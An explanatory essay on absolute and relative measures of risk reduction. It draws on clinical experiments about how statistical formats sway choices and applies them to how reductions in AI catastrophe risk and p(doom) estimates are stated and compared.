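# Absolute and Relative Measures of AI Risk Reduction

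## Ways of stating a reduction in risk

People commonly state a reduction in risk in two ways. The absolute risk reduction is the chance of a bad outcome without some action minus the chance with it. The relative risk reduction is that difference divided by the chance without the action. Medical researchers use both measures for drugs and screening tests, and so do people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes without saying which one they mean. On average, a benefit looks larger and persuades more people when it is stated in relative form.

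A drug for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, makes a convenient first example. In Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a summary from an organisation that reviews medical evidence, 10% of untreated people break a hip within three years, against 5% of people who take the drug every day. The 10% is the baseline risk: the probability of the bad outcome over a stated period if nobody takes the action. Write r₀ for the baseline risk and r₁ for the risk after the action, and the standard measures are:

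- absolute risk reduction = r₀ − r₁ = 10% − 5% = 5 percentage points
- relative risk reduction = (r₀ − r₁) / r₀ = 5 / 10 = 50%
- number needed to treat = 1 / (r₀ − r₁) = 1 / 0.05 = 20

The number needed to treat is how many people must take a drug, on average, for one of them to benefit. For example, the number is 20 if one in every 20 people who take a daily pill for three years avoids a hip fracture because of it. In this example, another one of the 20 breaks a hip despite the pill, and the other 18 would not have broken a hip even without it.

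Doctors can also give each risk as a natural frequency, which is a count of people. For example, 10 out of 100 people break a hip without the drug, and 5 out of 100 do with it.

All of these figures are correct, but a reader who has only the relative one cannot calculate the others. Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* that a 50% reduction can describe a fall from 10% to 5% or from 2% to 1%. It can also describe a fall from 20% to 10%. The numbers needed to treat for these three falls are 20, 100 and 10 respectively.

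Zacher and colleagues built a tool to teach the difference between absolute and relative risk reduction. Learners see two benefits of a cancer screening test, a reduction of 0.1% and a reduction of 25%, and judge which is more convincing. They then find out that both figures describe the same test. Dividing the absolute reduction by the relative one gives the baseline risk: 0.1% / 0.25 = 0.4%. So the risk fell from about 4 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000.

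The relative figure is useful because it often stays about the same from one group of people to another. Statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, cut the risk of a first heart attack by about 20% whatever a patient's other risk factors, according to Zacher and colleagues. A doctor can multiply that 20% by a patient's baseline risk to get the absolute reduction. The risk falls by 4 percentage points for someone who starts at 20%, and by 1 point for someone who starts at 5%.

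### What "a 10% reduction" can mean

A percentage reduction in risk is ambiguous unless it is labelled as relative or absolute. If the baseline is 20%, "a 10% reduction" can mean a fall to 18% (a relative reduction of a tenth) or to 10% (an absolute reduction of ten percentage points). Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out the two readings in symbols. A relative reduction by a fraction f turns a risk r into (1 − f)r, while an absolute reduction by f turns it into r − f. The readings agree only when the baseline is 100%. Otherwise the absolute reduction is larger by a factor of 1/r, which is 5 at a baseline of 20% and 100 at a baseline of 1%.

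In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians can "reduce the probability of x-risk by 0.1%", meaning the risk of human extinction caused by AI, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. Only the count of lives in that sentence shows that the reduction is absolute. The world has a little over eight billion people, and a thousandth of that is a little over eight million, so the 0.1% must be a tenth of a percentage point, or ten basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). If the mathematicians instead removed 0.1% of a 10% risk, the risk would fall by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000.

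A programme that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 10% to 9% achieves an absolute risk reduction of one percentage point and a relative risk reduction of 10%. A fundraiser could truthfully write that the programme "cuts the risk by 10%", but a reader who took this as an absolute figure would conclude that no risk remained. If the fundraiser instead wrote "by 1%", meaning the absolute reduction, a reader who took that as a relative figure would think that the remaining risk was 9.9%. The table compares the programme with the other cases.

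| Baseline risk | Risk after the action | Absolute risk reduction | Relative risk reduction | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 18% | 2 points | 10% | 50 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 9% | 1 point | 10% | 100 |
| 2% | 1% | 1 point | 50% | 100 |

The last column has to be read differently for AI, because there is only one world rather than a hundred patients. The 100 means that the programme has a one in a hundred chance of preventing an AI catastrophe this century. Of a hundred equally likely ways the century might go, 90 have no AI catastrophe with or without the programme, 9 have one despite the programme, and 1 has a catastrophe only without the programme.

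The same picture gives the relative figure a plain meaning too. Of the 10 centuries that were heading for catastrophe, the programme rescues 1, so a tenth is the chance that it works if it turns out to be needed. One in a hundred is the chance that it is needed and also works. (This assumes that the programme never causes a catastrophe. One that prevented three and caused two would show the same net reduction of one point.)

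### Which catastrophe, over which period, from which causes

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Thorstad quotes. It includes a future in which people survive but remain permanently in a far worse state than they could have reached. A disaster that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered. In the 10%-to-9% case, "AI catastrophe" means an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

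A probability of catastrophe also needs a period. Period risk is the risk within one stretch of time, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the risk that the outcome happens at least once over many such stretches. If the period risk is r and stays the same, the chance of getting through one period is 1 − r, the chance of getting through N periods in a row is (1 − r)^N, and so

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

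"A 10% risk" is ambiguous unless the period is stated. A constant risk of 10% per century gives a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over ten centuries. By the same formula, a constant 10% per decade gives about 65% over a century, whereas 10% for the whole century is only about 1% per decade.

The size of a reduction also depends on the period over which the risk is measured. Suppose the programme lowers the risk in this century from 10% to 9%, and the risk in each of the next nine centuries stays at 10%. The risk falls by one percentage point for this century, but the cumulative risk over the thousand years falls by only about 0.4 points, from 65.1% to 64.7%. If the programme somehow held the risk at 9% in all ten centuries, the cumulative risk would fall to 61.1%.

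Background risk is the risk from all sources that the action leaves unchanged. It is easy to confuse with baseline risk, which is the total probability of the chosen outcome before anyone acts, including the part that the action will remove. Thorstad's example is work against engineered diseases. Let b be the chance that an engineered disease ends humanity in a given century, and n the chance that something else does. If the two never strike in the same century, which Thorstad assumes for simplicity, the total risk per century is r = b + n. The baseline for existential catastrophe as a whole is r. The background risk for this work is n, all of which would remain even with a perfect defence against engineered diseases.

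Rough figures for AI come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. Asked to suppose that AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. (A global catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a lower bar than existential catastrophe.) Medians do not subtract exactly, but suppose other causes add five percentage points to the total and this amount stays fixed. A programme that reduces the AI risk from 10% to 9% then reduces the total from 15% to 14%. The absolute reduction is one percentage point in both cases, but the relative reduction is a tenth of the AI risk and a fifteenth of the total, so a relative figure is incomplete unless it specifies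 which risk it refers to.

The same thing happens inside AI risk. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the probability of an AI catastrophe into four parts: the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p₁), the chance that it then takes over the important decisions (p₂), the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and the chance that an AI with good goals at the start cannot be corrected when they later turn out wrong (p₄). Catastrophe follows from a bad start or from a good start that goes wrong, which gives

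p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

"P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. One illustration sets all four of its parts at 50%, which gives a total of about 19%. If research then halves p₃, the chance of misaligned goals, from 50% to 25%, the total falls only to about 16%, a relative reduction of one sixth. The research doesn't change the chance that the AI arrives or takes over, and in some futures where it prevents a bad start, things still go wrong later. Even if the claim "Our method halves the chance of misaligned goals" is true, it doesn't mean that the method halves the chance of catastrophe.

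### How far apart the estimates lie

Many people in the field would accept the running case's round figure of 10%, but many would not. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", which Harford (2026) discusses in *The problem with P(doom)*. At the lower end, Growiec and Prettner report that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that. That figure may be too low, since forecasters on such a site could not collect points for correctly predicting extinction and so lose nothing by predicting survival.

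The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly, that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Under rapid progress, the estimate for the same event by 2050 was 5%.

Only some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Killing everyone within the next decade is a much narrower outcome than killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. A forecaster who agreed with the panel should therefore give Hubinger's outcome less than 5%, even assuming rapid progress, but Hubinger gives it more than 10%.

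Surveys with a looser question produce an even wider spread. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no period specified. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 AI models and got a median of 10%, with far less disagreement. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, so their agreement adds little evidence.

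Risk estimates from famous people are especially likely to change meaning when others repeat them. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes a different claim to him, a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

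Another problem with using any of these numbers as a baseline is that a baseline is the risk if the action is not taken, whereas a forecast normally includes the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. Some of the Institute's panel, for instance, expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If a forecaster expects a safety programme to go ahead, the baseline for that programme is somewhat higher than the forecast.

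The programme that takes the risk from 10% to 9% lowers it by a tenth, which is also one percentage point. These two descriptions give different results for people who start from other estimates. If the programme lowers any starting risk by a tenth, the absolute reduction is 0.3 points for someone who starts at 3% and 2.5 points for someone who starts at 25%, so the chance of making the difference is about 1 in 333 for the first person and 1 in 40 for the second. If it lowers any starting risk by one point, it removes a third of the risk for the first person and a twenty-fifth for the second. A one-point reduction is impossible for anyone who starts below 1%. Growiec and Prettner list one such estimate, 0.38%, from superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Two less familiar measures, the change in log-odds and the survival ratio, are attempts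 to state the effect in a form that depends less on the starting estimate.

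## Clinical experiments on relative and absolute figures

In most experiments on this question, researchers describe the same treatment to two randomly chosen groups, state its benefit as a relative figure to one group and as an absolute figure to the other, and ask everyone whether they would take it. A 2011 Cochrane review by Elie Akl and colleagues covers 83 comparisons of statistical formats from 35 studies. The review measured how much larger relative figures look and how much more persuasive they are, and it found that people understood relative and absolute figures about equally well.

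The studies used different questionnaires, so the reviewers converted the results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference (SMD). This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose people rate their willingness to take a drug from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The review's SMD for persuasiveness, 0.66, would mean that the relative group's average rating is about 1.3 points higher than the absolute group's. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the relative group would give a higher rating than a random member of the absolute group about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

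The table below shows the review's results for risk reductions. A positive number means the first format scored higher. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of values plausible given the data.

| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative v. absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
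| Relative reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

The interval for understanding runs from −0.39 to 0.43, so either format could have a moderate advantage that the studies were too few or too mixed to detect. In the bottom row, people see an absolute reduction as much larger than the equivalent number needed to treat, but are no more persuaded by it. Seeing a benefit as larger evidently doesn't always make people more willing to act on it.

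The reviewers also found that people understand natural frequencies better than percentages (SMD 0.69), but that finding comes entirely from studies of diagnostic and screening tests, in which people had to work out what a positive result means rather than judge how much a drug helps.

Akl and colleagues searched for studies only up to October 2007, but later work has found similar results. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed experiments on the general public and found 17 results comparing how relative reductions and absolute formats affected what people intended to do. In 14 of them the relative figure produced stronger intentions, and the other three showed no significant difference. Benda and colleagues rate this evidence as strong, but warn that their review recorded whether a format raised or lowered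 the perceived benefit, not whether it made the perception more accurate.

None of the 35 studies in the Cochrane review involved policy makers, and none measured what people did afterwards. Both gaps matter for anyone applying the evidence to AI funding. A postal survey by Fahey and colleagues comes close to filling the first. It asked 182 members of 13 health authorities in the Anglia and Oxford region of England how willing they would be to fund breast cancer screening and a rehabilitation programme for heart patients, with the same research results presented in four ways. Both programmes scored significantly higher when the results were given as a relative risk reduction than in any other format. The difference was larger for screening, where the outcome is rarer and the same relative reduction therefore gives a smaller absolute benefit. Because the respondents had budgets to allocate,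 they are a better stand-in for a grant committee than a sample of patients, although they too were only filling in a questionnaire.

The second gap remains mostly open. Benda and colleagues found few studies that tracked behaviour, so they grouped intentions and behaviour together.

### How much the effect varies

Patients were consistently more likely to choose a treatment when they read its relative benefit than when they read its absolute benefit, but the size of the difference varied. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Malenka and colleagues in which 57% of patients chose a medicine when they read its relative benefit and 15% when they read the absolute one. *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) reports that Hux and Naylor found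 corresponding figures of 88% and 42% for a drug that lowers cholesterol. Other trials found gaps of about 20 percentage points, and one Danish experiment found a gap of 6.

A pooled analysis of 31 experiments showed that much of this variation comes from the exact wording researchers chose for the relative and absolute figures. Physicians at first seemed less easily swayed than patients, but other features of the study designs largely accounted for that difference. Akl and colleagues likewise found no overall difference between health professionals and the public, which suggests that expertise in medicine, at least, offers little protection.

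The wording of an absolute figure also affects how people judge it. In a trial that Farmer and colleagues describe, Perneger and Agoritsas asked doctors whether a new drug was effective. When the doctors read that it lowered mortality by 2 percentage points, 68% said it was effective, compared with 52% when they read about the same change as a rise in survival and 94% when they read the relative reduction in mortality. By analogy, "raises humanity's chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 90% to 91%" will probably impress fewer people than "lowers the risk from 10% to 9%", although both describe the same change in absolute terms.

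Effect sizes in the clinical experiments vary too much to predict how many more donors an AI charity would gain by switching to relative figures. The evidence supports little more than a prediction that the number would be above zero.

### The statin trial

*The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) gives more detail than the pooled averages, because the researchers also measured what each participant cared about. They recruited 2,978 adults over the internet, most of them in North America or Norway. Each participant imagined having high cholesterol and being offered statins by a doctor, which would mean taking one pill a day and paying $50 a month.

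Every version used the same facts. Without the drug, the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease was 6%. The drug lowered it to 4.2%, a relative reduction of 30%. A computer assigned each participant to one of six formats, and the table shows how many chose the drug. The middle column gives the benefit calculated from the 6% and the 30%.

| Format | Benefit in this format | Chose the statin |
|---|---|---|
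| Relative risk reduction | 30% | 74% |
| Number needed to treat | about 56 people | 55% |
| Tablets needed for one person to benefit | about 200,000 | 55% |
| Risk with and without the drug | 4.2% and 6% | 53% |
| Natural frequencies | 42 and 60 in 1,000 | 52% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 1.8 points | 51% |

Five formats scored within four points of each other, and the relative format scored about twenty points higher. The number of tablets, though an odd measure, scored about as high as the other four.

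Before participants learned how well the drug worked, they rated getting heart disease, paying the extra $50 a month, and taking a pill every day on a scale from 0 ("no problem") to 100 ("very difficult"). Carling and colleagues subtracted the ratings for cost and pills from the rating for heart disease. Someone who rated heart disease at 80, the cost at 30 and the pills at 20 would score 30, which is close to the middle of the sample. The higher the score, the stronger the person's reasons, by their own account, to take the drug. A negative score means that they rated the cost and the pills together as a bigger problem than heart disease.

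For each format, the researchers then fitted a line relating these scores to the log-odds of choosing the drug (the logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it). The slope measures how strongly choices depend on values. A slope of zero would mean that choices did not depend on people's stated priorities, as might happen if the relative figure led everyone to the same choice.

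People who feared heart disease more were more likely to take the drug whatever format they saw. The slope on the values score was 0.015 for the relative format and between 0.009 and 0.013 for the others, all clearly above zero. The relative figure made people more likely to choose the drug across the range of scores. At the lower quartile of the values score, the fitted model predicts that 66% would choose the drug with the relative figure and 46% with the absolute formats. The shares were 76% and 55% at the median, and about 83% and 63% at the upper quartile.

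People with weak reasons to want the drug who saw the relative figure were slightly more likely to choose it (66%) than people with strong reasons who saw an absolute figure (63%). Across the middle half of the sample, the format of the figure mattered more than differences in what people wanted.

This still does not show which group chose well. People can reasonably differ on whether to take a pill every day for ten years to cut their risk by 1.8 points, and the trial does not establish that either 52% or 74% is the correct share to accept it. The relative group's choices could even be closer to correct if people who see an absolute figure dismiss benefits that they would value on reflection.

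The sample also has limits. Nearly two thirds of the participants had at least 17 years of education, the scenario had little or no personal relevance for 68% of them, and recruitment stopped well short of the planned 750 to 800 people per group. Among participants, 31% preferred natural frequencies, 30% preferred the relative reduction and only 5% preferred the absolute reduction. People who saw natural frequencies were also the most likely to feel that they understood the information. Carling and colleagues favour natural frequencies for these reasons, though people can feel that they understand information when they don't.

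### Big and small reductions get similar answers

If relative figures persuade people because the numbers are big, bigger numbers should persuade more people. *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions* (Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, 2008) tested this in face-to-face interviews with 1,519 Danes aged 40 and over. Each person imagined having a slightly raised risk of heart attack and being offered a cheap daily pill with mild side effects. The interview software picked the pill's relative risk reduction at random from 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%.

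When the reduction was 10%, 49% of people accepted the pill. At every higher level, acceptance was between 58% and 60%, so raising the reduction from 20% to 60% made no visible difference.

Half of the participants were also told the baseline risk, which was 10 deaths from heart attack per 1,000 similar patients within three years. From this they could calculate the absolute benefit, which ranged from 1 death avoided per 1,000 people at the lowest level to 6 at the highest. The baseline barely helped. Acceptance in this half rose from 50% at the lowest level to 64% at the highest, a weak trend that was no longer significant without the 10% group. The other half showed no trend, but the difference between the two halves was not statistically significant in a direct test. Overall acceptance was 57% with the baseline and 58% without it.

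Participants could respond much the same way to different benefits without being confused. Some people will take a cheap and harmless pill for any benefit and others dislike pills on principle, so neither group should care whether the figure is 20% or 60%. All of the benefits were also small in absolute terms. But a sixfold difference in benefit ought to sway more of the people in between. Perhaps stronger evidence of confusion is that 76% of participants said the size of the effect was not difficult to understand, and this share was the same with or without the baseline, so most of those without it did not notice that they lacked a number they needed.

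Absolute figures do not clearly remove this insensitivity. Stovring, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Communicating effectiveness of intervention for chronic diseases*, offered another imaginary heart drug to 1,169 people in the Danish city of Odense. Among those who first saw an absolute reduction, 60% accepted a drug that cut the risk by 2 percentage points, 71% accepted at 4 points, 72% at 5 and 67% at 10. Each figure comes from only about 70 people, so the drop at 10 points may be due to chance. People seem to respond mainly to being told that a treatment works, and only weakly to the size of its effect.

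Dentists did little better in a trial whose questions had correct answers. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) gave 101 dentists in Rio de Janeiro a scenario about gum disease. Of 100 untreated patients, 4 would lose several teeth, compared with 3 of 100 given treatment and 2 of 100 given treatment plus antibiotics. One group read these absolute numbers, and the other read that the baseline was 4% and that the two treatments reduced it by 25% and 50%. The dentists then had to state how many patients in 100 would avoid losing teeth because of each treatment, for which the correct answers were 1 and 2.

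Only 31% of the absolute group and 25% of the relative group got both answers right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the treatment with antibiotics alone, 50% of the absolute group answered correctly, compared with 29% of the relative group.

The wrong answers followed a pattern. In the relative group, the most common answers were 25 and 50, because dentists read "a 25% reduction" as 25 patients saved in every 100. In the absolute group, 97 and 98 were about as common as the correct answers. Dentists who answered 97, for example, saw that 3 in 100 treated patients lost teeth and credited the treatment with saving the other 97, although 96 of them would have kept their teeth without it. 69% of the relative group and 45% of the absolute group believed that at least one of the treatments would save 20 or more patients in 100.

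Readers could make the same two errors about the AI programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. They may take "cuts the risk by 10%" to mean a 10% chance of saving the world, or hear "the risk will be 9%" and credit the programme with the entire 91% chance that things go well. The second mistake should be harder to make if the message includes a count of the 90 centuries in 100 that would have gone well anyway. Nadanovsky and colleagues suggest that researchers test messages of this kind for dental patients.

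The dental trial also contradicts the usual finding on perceived size. Dentists in the absolute group rated the treatment as more effective (6.1 out of 10, against 4.5, without antibiotics), and the two groups were about equally willing to recommend antibiotics. The misunderstanding may explain the higher ratings, since anyone who thinks a treatment rescues 97 patients in 100 will rate it highly. With 101 participants, the trial can't overturn the larger body of evidence, but it shows that absolute numbers can also make a benefit look larger than it is.

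### Guessing the missing baseline

News stories often leave out the baseline, so readers have to estimate it themselves. Farmer and colleagues tested how well readers do this in an experiment on the BBC News website, which ran in March 2019 and appeared in print in November 2026. It used a real news story reporting that people who ate more mushrooms had lower rates of mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking that falls short of dementia. One version gave the reduction as 50%, while the other gave the rates as 19 in 100 for people who ate few mushrooms and 9 in 100 for those who ate many. The story ended with a link to a survey, which 1,093 readers completed.

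The 189 readers who saw only the 50% figure, without the baseline risk, had to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median guesses were 17 and 9 in 100, close to the true values of 19 and 9.

Farmer and colleagues count 97% of the individual readers who weren't given the absolute figures as wrong. That standard is severe because hardly anyone could be expected to guess two unstated numbers exactly, so the size of the errors is a fairer measure. The median error was 11 percentage points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower, compared with zero among readers who had seen the absolute figures and only needed to remember them. Thirty of the 189 readers who had to estimate the figures gave numbers that implied that mushrooms raised the risk.

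The comparison is a little unfair because readers of the relative version had to guess the absolute risks that other readers could remember. But it shows the effect of leaving out information that would have taken only a few words to include. Readers rated the two versions equally interesting and equally easy to follow. Ratings of how easy the relative version was to follow fell only when readers first had to estimate the absolute risks, presumably because the question made them notice what they did not know.

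Readers also confused the two measures in the opposite direction. Farmer and colleagues asked readers of the absolute version for the relative reduction, which was 53%. The most common answer was 10%, the difference in percentage points. The question was ambiguous, and the researchers treat the result with caution, but the ambiguity that confused these readers also makes "a 10% reduction" in AI risk hard to interpret.

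The crowd's success depended on guesses that scattered evenly around the truth. Farmer and colleagues doubt that this would hold for a rare or obscure risk, such as a disease that strikes 1 person in 10,000, and older research supports their doubt. *What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) reviews surveys in which Americans estimated how many people die from various causes. People overestimated causes with fewer than ten deaths a year, such as fireworks and botulism, almost a hundredfold. They underestimated major causes, such as heart disease and cancer, almost tenfold, and were about right for causes with around 1,000 deaths a year. Readers apply a relative reduction to whatever baseline they have in mind, so a hundredfold error in the baseline leads to a hundredfold error in the perceived benefit.

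This would explain a puzzle in the telephone survey by Hembroff and colleagues. They asked 952 adults in Michigan whether a friend should take a drug for a bone disease, and then added a side effect. Some heard that the drug would double her risk of breast cancer. Others heard that it would raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. "Double" cut the share who recommended the drug by more than two thirds, and the absolute figures cut it by less. Yet when the news was a side benefit, a fall in the risk of heart disease, the format made no apparent difference to how many recommended the drug. Hembroff and colleagues suspect that the absolute risk of heart disease was close to what people had already assumed. The stated risk of breast cancer was probably far below what they assumed. (Benda and colleagues left this survey out of their synthesis because it lacked the relevant significance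 tests, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it proves it.)

Guesswork cannot be the whole explanation, however. When Sorensen and colleagues supplied the baseline, people made almost the same choices as before, and most of the dentists got the answers wrong even with the baseline in front of them. Printing the baseline helps readers who lack it, but those who have it and do not use it need someone to do the subtraction for them.

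### Persuading and misleading

Most of the clinical experiments measured only choices and impressions, so they are better evidence that a format persuades people, in the sense of changing what they choose, than that it misleads them. To show that a format misleads, researchers need to find that it gives people a false belief or leads them to a choice they would reverse if they knew more. The results on perceived size have the same limit. An SMD of 0.41 means that a benefit looks larger in relative form than in absolute form, but this could be because the relative form makes it look too large, the absolute form makes it look too small, or both.

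In 2011, Akl and colleagues cautiously concluded that relative figures "could lead to misinterpretation". *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format of the Summary-of-Findings*, a later trial protocol that cites the review as its authors' own earlier work, is less cautious and calls the perceived reductions "(misleadingly) larger". *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* goes further and classes giving relative risks instead of absolute ones as a form of non-honesty. Whether those judgements are fair depends on how people respond when they get the rest of the information.

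Stovring and colleagues asked people in Odense twice whether they would accept a drug. People first answered after being shown the drug's effect in a single format, and again after being shown it in several formats together with a picture. Acceptance fell from 73% to 67% among those who had started with the relative figure, while it was 67% both times among those who had started with the absolute figure.

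In the relative group, people who changed their answers mostly went from yes to no. A tenth of those who had said yes changed to no, or about 7% of the whole group. In the absolute group, about 3% withdrew a yes and nearly as many withdrew a no, so some wavering is normal.

This is the best evidence here that relative figures mislead as well as persuade, and it suggests a modest effect. Nine in ten of the people who said yes to the relative figure gave the same answer when asked again. The six-point gap in the first round could also have been due to chance, and the formats did not differ significantly in how often people kept their first answer. But people like to be consistent, so asking the same person twice could understate how many were misled. Stovring and colleagues also concede that it is unclear whether their participants fully understood even the comprehensive version.

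Trade-offs provide stronger evidence of error, because relative figures can lead people to the wrong option. In the Michigan survey, some people eventually heard about both side effects of the bone drug. In absolute terms, breast cancer rose from 1 to 2 in 10,000, while heart disease fell from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500. The drug therefore caused 1 extra case of cancer for every 30 cases of heart disease it prevented, and it also protected the bones. In relative terms, one risk doubled and the other fell by more than half, so the harm seems at least as large as the benefit. People who heard both in relative terms mostly advised against the drug, and twice as many recommended it when they heard both in absolute terms. Unless breast cancer is about thirty times worse than heart disease, the relative figures led people to give worse advice. The contraceptive pill scare also arose from the doubling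 of a tiny risk.

Preferring a relative figure can be reasonable, though. Experiments on saving lives in groups show that some people care about what share of a problem an action removes. Farmer and colleagues accept that a relative figure may suit a danger that is unlikely, severe and easy to guard against, and give the seat belt as their example. An AI catastrophe would be severe, but people disagree about whether it is unlikely or easy to guard against. Farmer and colleagues also note that absolute numbers can be more sensational. For example, "unemployment rises by 18,000" sounds worse than "unemployment rises by 0.1%". The equivalent for AI is the expected number of lives saved. Cutting extinction risk from 10% to 9% would save about 80 million lives in expectation, and a fundraiser who wanted to impress would surely choose that figure over "1 percentage point" or "10%".

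### An outcome with no known base rate

All of these experiments concern outcomes that doctors have counted many times. The 6% risk of heart disease and the 19 in 100 with cognitive impairment come from real patients, so researchers could mark a reader's guess as right or wrong. Nobody has a count of AI catastrophes. When readers of "this programme cuts AI risk by a tenth" fill in their own baseline, there is no true value to check their guesses against, and no reason to expect their errors to cancel out as they did on the BBC website. Most AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave estimates between 0% and 70%, so a tenth off their own estimates could mean anything from nothing to seven percentage points.

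Some of these findings should still apply to AI risk. The dentists made arithmetic mistakes, and a person who reads a 25% relative reduction as 25 patients in 100 will make the same mistake about catastrophes. People are likely to be at least as insensitive to size when nobody has experienced the outcome. Relative figures are probably more persuasive for AI risk too, since they are consistently more persuasive across diseases and audiences, but this extrapolates from questionnaires about personal health to decisions about a risk that everyone shares.

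The usual medical remedy, replacing relative figures with absolute ones, carries over least well to AI risk. Doctors can replace "30% lower" with "from 6% to 4.2%" and inform the patient better, because both new numbers rest on data. Someone who describes the effect of an AI safety programme as "from 10% to 9%" instead of "a tenth lower" has added a personal estimate of the baseline, which a reader may have good reason to reject. The absolute figure of one percentage point overstates the benefit tenfold for a reader who accepts that the programme removes a tenth of the risk but puts that risk at 1%.

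## Experiments on valuing lives saved and extinction averted

Patients in the clinical experiments chose treatments for themselves, whereas governments and donors pay for AI safety programmes, which protect everyone or no one. Psychologists have studied choices of this kind by asking people how much they would pay, or want a government to pay, for public benefits such as saving lives. The answers depend partly on the share of a problem the money would solve, and change surprisingly little with the amount of good it would do.

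### Mistaking a share for an amount

*Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation* (Baron, 1997) reports two experiments. In the first, people said how much they would pay for government medical insurance against various diseases. The number of patients whom treatment would cure stayed the same, while the number it would not cure varied. People offered less when there were more incurable patients.

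Suppose that in a country of a million people, one disease strikes 200 people a year and another strikes 1,000, and treatment cures 100 people a year of each. A person's chance of catching the disease and being cured in a given year is 1 in 10,000 for both. But treatment cures 50% of people who have the first disease and only 10% of those who have the second, and it is easy to mistake these cure rates for the value of the insurance.

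The AI programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% still leaves a catastrophe in nine centuries out of a hundred, and these correspond to the "incurable" cases. People would therefore probably pay less for it than for a programme that lowers the risk from 1% to zero, although both prevent a catastrophe in one century out of a hundred.

In Baron's second experiment, people imagined that the government had received a windfall and said how much of it they would spend on reducing various risks. Some descriptions gave the reduction as a percentage and others as a number of lives saved. The format made no difference to how much people would spend, even though they knew that some risks were more common than others.

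Stating the benefit as a percentage rather than a number of lives should have changed people's answers. Suppose one disease kills 100,000 people a year and another kills 1,000. Cutting deaths by 10% saves 10,000 lives from the first disease and 100 from the second, so someone who values the number of lives saved should pay far more to fight the first. If each programme saves 100 lives, that person should pay the same for both. Someone who values the proportion of deaths prevented should pay the same for both 10% reductions, but more to save 100 lives from the second disease, where they are a tenth of the deaths rather than a thousandth. People who answer both questions alike are apparently not distinguishing the two measures.

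Baron concludes that people have a general tendency to confuse proportions with differences, and suspects that journalists and perhaps even epidemiologists share it. The results agree with work by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues and by Jenni and Loewenstein. Confusion explains the results better than a considered preference for solving a large share of a problem, because such a preference could account for the insurance experiment but not the windfall one.

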